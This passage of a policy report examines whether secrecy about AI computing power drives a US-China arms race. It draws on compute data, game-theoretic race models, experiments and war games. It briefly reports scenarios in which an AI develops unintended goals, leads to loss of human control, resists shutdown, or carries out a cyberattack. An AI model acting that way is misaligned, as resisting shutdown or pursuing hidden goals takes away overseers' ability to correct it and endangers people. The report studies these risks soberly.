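# Secret Supercomputers and the US-China Race in AI Computing Power

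## AI computing power, secrecy and the idea of an arms race

The United States and China lead the world in building the large computers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Neither country publishes a full inventory of these machines. Companies own most of them and treat their number and size as business secrets. Smugglers brought some of China's chips into the country, and Chinese firms rent others in data centers abroad. A common worry is that if neither government can see how much computing power the other has, both will assume the worst, build faster to stay safe, and take less care over what they build. Judging this worry requires knowing what these computers do, how analysts count them, and what would have to be true for secrecy to drive a race.

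### Why computing power matters

"Compute" usually means the computing power used to train or run AI. A training run produces an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers, over weeks or months, until the model predicts its training data well.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared the compute used for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They separated the effect of compute from the effects of methods shared across the field, each company's own techniques, and the quirks of individual models. Among the best models, compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance. The top model at the end of the period used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the top model at the start, while shared improvements in method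 cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of only 7.5. They estimated that a model that answers half the questions correctly would answer about 69% correctly after a tenfold increase in compute, other things being equal.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale of capability, capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Each further gain of the same size therefore requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Developers have still increased the compute behind leading language models about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

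Better methods can make up for some missing compute, and for a good deal of it below the frontier. Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. Among the major developers, the smallest model that could pass a modest threshold needed 50 times less compute at the end of the period than at the start. A country with fewer chips can therefore follow at a distance with fairly little compute, which is roughly what Chinese developers have done. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a US House committee, Chan (2026) put their best models several months or more behind the American ones. Taking the lead is harder, and some improvements in method themselves depend on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to the transformer, a new network design, and a better balance between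 model size and the amount of training data. Both improve performance more on bigger computers, though the paper had to extrapolate from smaller experiments to reach that result.

Most of these findings concern the final training run, which is only part of the demand for compute. Epoch AI found that final runs took a minority of the compute used for research and development at three AI companies, one American and two Chinese. The rest went to uses such as experiments and producing training data. Finished models also need compute. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *More compute, more capability* that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, perform better in tests when they are allowed to use more compute before stopping. Developers can also spread one training run over several sites. A country's total compute is therefore a better guide to what it can do with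 AI than its largest single machine, and a secret supercomputer would matter mainly for what it added to that total.

### Supercomputers and AI data centers

News reports often use "supercomputer" for both scientific supercomputers and AI data centers. Here, the word has its older, narrower meaning of a large machine built mainly for high-precision scientific calculation. The TOP500 list, published every June and November, ranks such machines by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations. An AI data center is a site filled with chips specialized for training and running AI. It often consists of several buildings, which Epoch AI counts as one site if they share an owner or operator and are within about ten kilometers of each other.

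Much of the technical difference is in numerical precision. A computer stores each number in a fixed count of binary digits, or bits. Sixty-four bits hold about 16 decimal digits, while eight bits hold one or two at best. A simulation of the climate or of a nuclear explosion repeats its arithmetic so many times that small rounding errors can spoil the answer, so scientists use 64 bits. AI models work with much rougher arithmetic, so developers train them with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and chip designers have taken advantage of this.

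This report gives computing speeds in exaflop/s, or billions of billions of calculations a second. A speed means little without the precision of the calculations. For example, the H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022 and that became the industry's standard for comparison, runs at different speeds at different precisions. The speeds below come from Nvidia's specifications, but the 16-bit and 8-bit speeds are half the published figures, which assume a shortcut that skips zeros and that most training runs do not use.

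| Precision | Peak speed of one H100 (trillion calculations a second) | H100s needed for 1 exaflop/s |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 67 | about 15,000 |
| 16-bit | 989 | about 1,000 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | about 505 |

The last row also gives the unit analysts now use to count AI chips, the H100-equivalent (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one H100, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets at 1,979 trillion 8-bit calculations a second. A data center with a peak speed of 100 exaflop/s at 8-bit precision therefore has about 50,500 H100e.

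LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, is the world's top-ranked supercomputer but a small one for AI purposes. It took first place on the TOP500 in June 2026 with 2.198 exaflop/s, as TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) announced, and kept that place in November. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis, has about 1.1 million H100e, or some 2,200 exaflop/s. Comparing these two figures would wrongly suggest that Colossus 2 is a thousand times faster at the same work, because LineShine's figure is a measured 64-bit speed and Colossus 2's is a theoretical 8-bit peak. A second test, which allows lower precision, is a better guide. LineShine reached 7.92 exaflop/s on it and came fourth, behind three US government machines led by El Capitan in California, which reached 16.7. LineShine has no chips of the kind that speed up low-precision work. On paper, about 8,000 H100s running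 at 16 bits would match its result, though it would take somewhat more in practice because no machine sustains its peak. Even 16,000 H100s would be less than 2% of Colossus 2.

Governments and universities built the leading supercomputers for research and weapons work, while companies build AI data centers to sell services. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues assembled data on about 500 machines suited to AI training. They found that companies' share of total performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. Their data cover only 10 to 20% of what exists, and the true shift may be larger because companies publish less than governments do.

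The H100e is a rough unit. Pilz and colleagues warn that nobody has standardized it, and some analysts calculate it from 16-bit speed. It also ignores memory and the links between chips, which matter a lot for running models. The H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, counts for only about 0.15 H100e. Yet *ChinaTalk's How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, calls it arguably better than the H100 at running models. Estimates of a single site can also differ. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at about 1.1 million H100e in its list of data centers but at 1.5 million on its dashboard.

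### Who builds, and where the balance stands

In the United States, companies do most of the building. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In China, large companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance build too, but local governments also build computing centers, and the state runs national ones. LineShine is in one of the national centers, and a team from Sun Yat-sen University, a public institution, led its development. As of late 2026, the United States is well ahead in AI compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China.

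### From secrecy to a race

An arms race is a build-up in which each side adds capacity because of what it believes the other has or will have. Two countries can both build quickly for their own reasons without being in an arms race.

A security dilemma can lead to an arms race even if neither state is an aggressor. When one state takes steps to protect itself, its rival feels less safe and responds, which alarms the first state in turn. Computing power is prone to this because the same data center can run a chatbot, search for new drugs or sort intelligence for an army, and an outside observer cannot tell which. Secrecy about how much computing power a state has adds to the uncertainty about how it intends to use it.

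The argument that secrecy makes an arms race worse depends on several steps. Each side builds computing power without seeing the other's total, so each plans for the worst case, which speeds up the build-up and reduces caution. If any step fails, the conclusion does not follow, so it is useful to ask what evidence would support each one.

Both countries are clearly building AI computing capacity, but an arms race also requires that they build at least partly in response to each other. Plans that grow after news of the rival's capacity would support this, as would officials who cite the rival when they ask for money. A build-up that follows customers and profits would count against it, and there is some sign of that. Epoch AI's dashboard shows quarterly additions of AI computing capacity growing roughly sixfold in 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, and about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.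 That looks like an industry responding to demand, although worldwide totals cannot rule out rivalry as a second motive. Chan also doubts that the two countries are running the same race, because on this account Chinese policymakers want AI in factories and hospitals more than they want artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that could match people across most tasks. Yet the same testimony contains a clear case of one country reacting to the other. US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, pushed Chinese leaders into a much larger effort to make their own. This case does not fit the secrecy argument well, however, because China was reacting to controls that the US government had announced in public.

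The public record supports the claim that neither side can see the other's total. ChinaTalk added up every known source of Chinese compute and arrived at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million, and said that no tight range could be known. It was least certain about smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. American companies hold some of the missing data. ChinaTalk asked the four major US cloud providers how much of their compute serves firms based in China, and none would answer. Pilz and colleagues observe that governments increasingly lack data even on the machines in their own countries.

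But intelligence agencies may be able to count computing power that a newsletter cannot, and they do not publish their estimates. Uncertainty also matters only if it is large enough to change a decision. The top of ChinaTalk's range is about a quarter of the 20 million H100e that it cites for the whole world, so an American planner who believed the highest figure would still think the United States was ahead. A Chinese planner can learn about many of the largest American sites from company announcements and satellite photographs, but Epoch AI estimates that its list covers only 46% of the world's AI compute. Both countries may well have secret computing power, but in different amounts.

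The best evidence that officials plan for the worst case would be internal documents, such as a budget based on the highest estimate of a rival's computing power when the middle estimate would have justified less. Evidence that a government used the middle estimate, or built as fast as it could regardless of what the rival had, would count against the claim. The second is a serious possibility for a country short of chips, and in that case a better count of the rival's machines would not affect how much it built. Internal documents of this kind usually stay classified for decades, which is why the Cold War record is useful here.

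The last step in the chain makes two claims, that fear speeds up construction and that it reduces caution, and either could be true without the other. Fear can speed up construction only if builders are able to go faster, and much of the time they may have little room to do so. Epoch AI puts the building time of a gigawatt-scale data center at about two years, and China's builders cannot freely buy the best chips. Even without any extra building, developers could become less careful about such things as testing a model before release, guarding it against theft, and stopping a training run that goes wrong. Evidence for this second claim would be a company or ministry that cut such work and gave the rival country's unknown capacity as its reason. A firm that cut it to beat a domestic competitor would also be acting in haste, but its decision would not support the claim.

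Even a good example of haste would not show that secrecy caused it. Two rivals who knew exactly how much computing power the other had might race just as hard, or harder if they found they were evenly matched. Testing the effect of secrecy would require comparing the same rivalry with more secrecy and with less, but there has been only one contest between the United States and China over AI.

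## Game-theoretic models: does secrecy make a race more dangerous?

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. With a game-theoretic model, researchers can compare the same rivalry under more and less secrecy, which they can't do with the real contest. In this literature, though, a small change in the assumptions can reverse the answer. Nearly all the formal work on AI is about risk-taking rather than faster building.

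### A race between teams that can cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

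A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity. A team does not mind who wins when e = 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1. Dropping every precaution adds only one point to a team's score, so when the maximum µ is large, recklessness rarely makes up for weak capability.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own. The case with two teams that know each other's capability takes a few lines. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ (delta), and suppose that the leader chooses safety s. The other team, the laggard, can let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e) to it on average. Or it can overtake. For that it needs a slightly higher score than the leader, and since it starts Δ behind, it must cut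 its own safety to just below s − Δ. It then wins, and its payoff is about s − Δ. Overtaking does not pay as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it sets its safety level s to its lead divided by the enmity, Δ/e, or to 1 if its lead is larger than e. With enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, for example, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the risk disappears. Closer races are more dangerous, and two exactly equal teams would take no precautions.

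### What each team knows

One case for comparing levels of secrecy is a race between two teams with full enmity (e = 1), each equally likely to have any capability from 0 to 1 (µ = 1). If capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead. Two numbers picked at random between 0 and 1 are on average 1/3 apart, so the leader's average safety is 1/3 and the average risk of disaster is 2/3.

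Now suppose each team knows only its own capability. In equilibrium, each sets its safety at half its capability. To see why, assume the rival does this, so the rival's score is also half its capability. A team with capability x that chooses safety s then beats any rival whose capability is below 2(x − s). Its expected payoff is s × 2(x − s), which is highest at s = x/2. The stronger team always wins, and the stronger of two random teams has an average capability of 2/3. Average safety is therefore 1/3, and the risk is again 2/3.

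In the last case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Both teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the same amount, and each extra win is worth s. But disaster also becomes slightly more likely in the half of cases that it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = 1/2, so the risk of disaster is 1/2.

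It therefore helps when teams do not know their own strength, and this accounts for the entire drop from 2/3 to 1/2. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble than one that does not know how strong it is. Hiding a team's strength from its rival, which is what people usually mean by secrecy between states, changes nothing in this example.

It does make a difference at other values. The table gives the average risk of disaster for two teams, worked out from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

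| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the second row, secrecy between rivals lowers the risk. When capabilities are hidden, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. When capabilities are public, any close race is dangerous, even between two strong teams. In the third row, where there is less enmity, secrecy raises the risk. A modest lead is now enough for a leader to be completely safe if it can see that lead, but a weak team that cannot see its rival's capabilities still cuts corners.

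According to the paper's abstract, danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities. The formulas support only the narrower claim that the risk is never higher when teams know nothing than when they know something. Beyond that, the effect of openness depends on enmity and on how much capability matters. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this in the body of the paper, and they add in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Their model leaves out trust-building because the teams choose only once.

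### Adding luck

In that model the team with the better score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this rule with a weighted lottery between two states. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, then

probability that state 1 wins = exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)].

The number m is the race's "decisiveness". When m is 0, each state is equally likely to win. As m grows without limit, the state with the better score always wins and the model becomes the earlier one. At m = 6, a state that is 0.1 ahead wins about 65% of the time.

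Luck makes everyone safer because it reduces the advantage gained by cutting corners. It also changes the effect of disclosure. In a worked case with enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found public capabilities to be safer than private ones when m was below about 6, where luck matters more, and more dangerous above it. Two states that can see they are nearly level have a strong reason to cut corners only if a tiny edge decides the race, so that reason weakens quickly as luck increases. It weakens much more slowly for a state that knows it is weak but cannot see its rival's capability.

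Even where openness is more dangerous than secrecy, the difference may be small. If all luck is removed from this case, the risk under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas is about 49% whether capabilities are private or public.

Disclosure also helps when it reveals a wide gap, since a state that learns it is far behind may stop competing. Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, the US government saw that it had a close rival and sped up its own delayed satellite program. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, and no rival raced against it. Most countries know they are far behind the nuclear powers and do not try to catch up. In the missile race of the late 1950s, by contrast, the US Air Force wrongly believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles rapidly.

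Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to fit their categories, so the cases show that the mechanisms are plausible but do not test the model. Even so, the missile case fits awkwardly, because they distinguish races to invent a dangerous technology from competitions to accumulate existing weapons, and the missile competition was mostly about accumulation.

In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. In an extension that matters for AI, the loser can cause one too, by running dangerous tests during the race. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution, so it becomes less careful, whatever it knows about the other.

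### Seeing whether a rival has slowed down

These models don't allow for an agreement, because no state can watch its rival and respond. When states can do this, secrecy also matters because a state may be willing to hold back only if it can tell that its rival is holding back too.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman apply this reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. They argue that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race only if the other races. Advocates of racing tend to see a prisoner's dilemma instead, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes and disputes this view.

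Katzke and Futerman's illustration gives each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. For the argument to work, a state that holds back alone must get 0 and a state that races alone must get 2, although the paper's table swaps these two numbers. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

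The conclusion depends heavily on the value of 10 assigned to mutual restraint. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, each state would need to be more than 50% confident in the other. If racing alone were worth more than 10, no amount of confidence would be enough, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman defend the high value of restraint by arguing that a race could provoke a war, produce a system that nobody controls, or give a few people enough power to end democratic government. A leader who thought these dangers small and the prize for winning enormous would reject their numbers, and better information about the rival's computers would not settle that disagreement.

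Information can still change the decision to build when the dangers look moderate. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If a clearer view of China's program lowered the second estimate below 10%, the United States would wait, by the same reasoning.

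Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, studied how a race depends on the speed at which each side detects that the other has stopped. Two firms advance a technology that might at any moment destroy the business of both, and each can stop permanently. When the risk is high enough, each would like to stop if the other does. If each sees the other stop immediately, both stop in every equilibrium. If detection is slow, the firm that stops first falls behind while its rival keeps advancing and the danger continues. Racing until disaster can then also be an equilibrium, although both firms would be better off stopping.

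Faster detection does not always help. If each firm suspects that the other might never stop, fast detection means it loses little by continuing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. When both firms wait for proof, neither stops. In one numerical example, each firm gives the other only about an 8% chance of being willing to stop. Shortening the average detection delay below about 2.3 units of time removes the equilibrium in which both stop, and stopping becomes possible again only when the delay falls to about 0.6. If the chance is above about 12%, there is no such range of delays in which stopping becomes impossible. The problem therefore seems limited to rivals with very little trust in each other, which may be a realistic description of two hostile states.

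In Fudenberg and Koh's later model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can slow down and speed up again. They call it "pacing" when firms advance no faster than safety research does. A firm's progress stays hidden until it releases an AI model. Suppose two firms agree to advance at half speed and progress stays hidden for a year. A firm that cheats can then get ahead by half a year of full-speed progress before its rival notices.

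Whether this ruins the agreement depends on how likely a disaster is. If the risk is low, the firms race even with short delays. If it is high, pacing is possible however long the delay, because no firm wants its technology to get far ahead of safety. Secrecy determines the outcome only when the risk is in between, where pacing is possible if the delay is below a critical length. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about profit-seeking firms, but they suggest in a footnote that the results might also apply to the United States and China.

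This gives some reason to treat two kinds of disclosure separately. Revealing a state's capability may show that the race is close, which can be dangerous in the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, whereas revealing only whether it has slowed down gives its rival the information needed for an agreement. In practice the same inspection might expose both, and states have often refused arms control because the monitoring would reveal too much. In the model in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a state cannot see whether its rival would use a decisive advantage against it, and no inspector could determine this, even by counting every chip.

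### Building more: a toy calculation

In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, capabilities are assigned randomly at the start and nobody can buy more. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that technology races are usually too short for a state to raise its military budget much. That argument is hard to accept for AI computing power, which the US and China keep adding. The assumption also leaves out worst-case planning, which is central to the worry about secrecy.

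A toy calculation with invented numbers isolates that behavior. Two states each start with 100 units of computing power, and neither wants a lead. In each round, each state estimates the other's total and builds until it matches the upper end of its estimate. The estimates are centered on the true total but have a margin of error. If the margin is 50%, each state thinks its rival might have 150 units, so each builds up to 150. In the next round, each thinks its rival might have 225.

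| Round | Exact counts | Margin of 10% | Margin of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 150 |
| 2 | 100 | 121 | 225 |
| 3 | 100 | 133 | 338 |
| 4 | 100 | 146 | 506 |
| 5 | 100 | 161 | 759 |

After n rounds each state has 100 × (1 + margin)ⁿ units. All the growth comes from the margin of error, since both states would have been content with 100. The extra units each state builds as a precaution are real capacity that the other must then plan for, so the build-up continues even though both estimates were centered on the true figure.

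Better estimates slow the build-up and sometimes stop it. If each state is satisfied with 80% of its upper estimate, a margin of 50% gives a target of 120 units, and both keep building. With a margin of 10%, the target is 88 units, which both already have.

The result depends on the motives the states are assumed to have. If each state wanted to be 20% ahead of the other, both would grow by 20% a round even with exact counts. A better count would also speed up building if it showed that the rival had more than the old upper estimate.

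The effect may also be hard to see in practice. A large data center takes about two years to build, and a round could hardly be shorter than that, so a margin of 50% would add at most about 22% a year. The industry is growing so much faster than this that such a loop could be running without anyone noticing it.

Building more computing power does not necessarily lead to more risk-taking. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modeled firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the chance of catastrophe depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Extra chips can be used for testing as well as training, so the risk depends partly on which of the two competition rewards.

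### Which assumptions fit the United States and China?

A two-player model is a simplification, because several American companies compete with one another as well as with Chinese ones. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with full enmity and µ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 50% to 80% when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and from 67% to 83% otherwise. Secrecy between the two governments would not reduce the pressure from domestic rivals.

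The assumption that the first to finish wins one large prize is also doubtful. If Chinese leaders mainly want AI in factories and hospitals, as Chan argues, an American lead in frontier models hurts them less than it does in the models of the race. Enmity is then lower, which tends to make openness safer than secrecy. But if either government comes to believe that the first superintelligence would give its owner military dominance, it would be more accurate to assume high enmity.

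The size of the gap is harder to judge. The United States is far ahead in computing power, which favors disclosure because neither side would discover a tie. But its best models may be only several months ahead of China's. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats how to measure the American lead as an open research question, which includes chip production and model theft as well as the models themselves. An inventory of chips would reveal only one ingredient of what these papers call capability, so it could show a comfortable lead even if the models were close.

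Decisiveness is also uncertain. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, and low when researchers must search widely for something that works. Computing power explains much of the best models' performance, so the AI race currently looks fairly decisive. If so, news of a close race would be more dangerous than it was when nobody knew which methods would succeed. An unexpected discovery could still make the race less decisive.

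The toy calculation's starting positions do not match the real ones, because the United States already has more computing power than even the highest plausible total for China. An American planner who wanted only to match that total would have no reason to build, but one who wanted to keep a fixed multiple of it would. The top of ChinaTalk's range is about 70% above its central estimate, so a planner who wanted a fixed multiple would aim for about 70% more computing power using the top figure than using the central one. China may lack the chips to respond to any estimate.

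All of these models take the amount of secrecy as given, but real states choose it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy. A government that expects a race has reasons to hide a weakness, conceal a lead, or exaggerate what it has in the hope that its rival will give up. If the most intense rivalries are also the most secretive, secrecy could be partly a result of the danger it appears to cause.

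## Scenarios, simulation games and the threat of sabotage

In a formal model, a researcher decides how each side responds to what it knows. In experiments and simulation games, real people make those decisions, although the designers still choose the rules and the news players receive. None of the exercises described here compared the same race at different levels of secrecy, but they can show how people behave when they learn or suspect that a rival is moving fast.

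### A technology race played for money

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyzed the choices of 338 people who were recruited online and matched in pairs. Each person played a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then ended at a random point, after nine rounds on average. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units of the experiment's currency, and tied players split the prize.

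Unsafe choices also created a risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The table gives the expected earnings under these rules in a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe.

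| Player's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |

One unsafe round is enough to win the whole prize instead of half, so the temptation to play unsafely is strong at every level of risk. But a rival who sees the move can respond.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and expected people's general appetite for risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The main findings are less secure because they come from patterns the two looked for afterward. The clearest is that people responded to their rivals. When a player was level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just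 made one.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each additional step a player was ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of that player making an unsafe choice. But that estimate is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out each player's first move. For players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe rival, the estimate runs slightly in the opposite direction, with those further ahead more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that none of these associations establishes cause and effect.

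Every player could see the rival's previous move, earnings, accumulated risk and position, so the experiment cannot show how secrecy affects behavior. It suggests that openness can encourage haste as well as restraint, because players can copy an unsafe move only after seeing it. Secrecy might prevent such copying, or it might lead players to imagine unsafe moves that never happened. Hiding the rival's moves from half of the pairs could show which effect occurs. Even then, the players would be individuals risking their own small earnings, whereas a government or company racing to build AI could put everyone else at risk.

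### Intelligence Rising

Simulation games offer much less of this control but a richer setting. In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, teams compete to develop advanced AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that there are typically four teams, which represent governments such as those of China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours, or about three in a shortened version. Ross Gruetzemacher, a professor at Wichita State University and one of the game's creators, told Axios that attempts to make it much shorter had failed.

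Gruetzemacher and fellow facilitators reviewed 43 games played over four years. Races tended to make the game's world unstable. Players often negotiated international agreements but struggled to maintain them. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change a game's direction.

The trouble with agreements fits the argument that rivals who would both prefer restraint still need some way to trust each other. But this evidence is largely the recollections of people who ran the game, and a game designed to teach players about the dangers of an AI race is likely to produce dangerous races. The 43 games also share a design, and facilitators help decide what happens after each move, so the games are not independent tests. The players are not a random sample of officials either, and people who choose to spend an afternoon on an AI policy game probably take the prospect of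 powerful AI more seriously than most of those who would make the real decisions.

### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND, an American policy research organization, runs shorter exercises about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Girven of RAND reports that its team ran 52 two-hour sessions over about a year, based on nine crisis scenarios. The sessions totaled more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at about 13 players per session.

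*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, a scenario that begins with news that might set off a race. The players advise the US president, and a simulated National Security Advisor leads the discussion. They first receive intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a program to reach AGI within 12 months. Later they learn that a leading American company wants direct government support because it has crossed a performance threshold that it believes amounts to AGI.

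The players discussed whether the Chinese timeline was technically believable instead of simply accepting the most alarming reading, and they wanted the government to be able to judge such claims for itself. They also debated what was holding American companies back and often favored more capital investment and looser energy regulation. Some suggested giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

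Players disagreed about the response largely because they disagreed about AGI. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hinder Chinese work, while those more worried about the technology itself were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. Predd and colleagues found that players who expected a lasting benefit from being first also favored more aggressive action, taken so quickly that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures.

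Two Moonshots therefore provides some evidence that news of a rival's program can create pressure to build. It is harder to tell how much of that pressure came from China, because the American company's request gave players a separate reason to discuss chips, money and electricity. Nobody played the Chinese government, so the game could not produce a build-up in which each side reacts to the other. All six groups also received the same striking report. The exercise would have been more informative about secrecy if some groups had received a wide range of estimates, or reliable evidence that the program was small.

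Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran a RAND scenario called Robot Insurgency four times. Players advising the US government had to respond to an AI cyberattack, and one of their main needs was to work out who or what was behind it. A state that cannot identify its attacker may blame a rival for an accident, which matters for any plan that relies on secret sabotage.

### *AI 2027*

In the best-known written scenario, both governments know a good deal about each other but still race recklessly. *AI 2027*, published by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors in April 2025, is a detailed forecast told as a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent. In the story, China's government brings its leading AI researchers together in 2026 and directs most new chips to a single secured zone beside a nuclear power plant. Early in 2027, Chinese agents steal one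 of OpenBrain's most advanced models. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has cut the zone's outside connections.

The decisive moment comes when OpenBrain finds signs that its newest AI has goals its makers did not intend. Slowing down would be safer, but DeepCent is only about two months behind. In one ending the Americans continue and humanity loses control, and in the other they slow down. The main pressure to continue comes from the belief that the rival is close, which better intelligence would only have confirmed. In some of the formal models, openness is dangerous for a similar reason, because it can reveal that the rivals are nearly tied.

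*AI 2027* is a forecast from April 2025, and its dates have already begun to pass. China's known computing power at the end of 2026 is still spread among companies, local governments and national centers. In December 2025 the forecasters released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than *AI 2027* had.

The plot of *AI 2027* also depends heavily on a few choices by its writers. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from the same organization, AI Futures Project, changes two main assumptions. One change is that the AI that OpenBrain shuts down in the cautious ending now resists. The rest of the story unfolds very differently, and the writers attribute most of the difference to the two changes. Such a scenario can show that a chain of events is consistent, but its ending is not evidence of what a race would lead to.

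### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *AI 2027*, the cyberattacks that follow a theft fail. If each side expected its rival's sabotage to succeed, it might never bid for dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a theory of deterrence on this idea.

The 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state that builds superintelligence and keeps control of it could dominate its rivals. If the state loses control, its rivals are in danger as well. A rival therefore has reason to fear the project whatever its builder intends, and will disable it rather than wait. Since each state knows that the other would do this, neither tries to build superintelligence. The paper calls this result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

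*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* ranks possible sabotage by severity, with cyberattacks and tampering with models near the bottom and the destruction of data centers or chip supply chains near the top. It cites as precedents the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases show that states do sabotage projects they fear, but they are poor evidence that the threat of sabotage deters such projects. Each target had gone ahead with its program, and North Korea went on to build nuclear weapons. None of the cases involved two powers that could each sabotage the other in the same way.

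If MAIM did work, it would weaken the case for racing. *Against racing to AGI* favors it partly for this reason, since a state that expects its rival to sabotage a fast project gains little by hurrying. But a state must also believe that its rival would notice. Suppose a successful bid for dominance is worth V to the state that makes it, a sabotaged bid costs that state L, and the rival detects and stops the bid with probability q. The bid is worth making if

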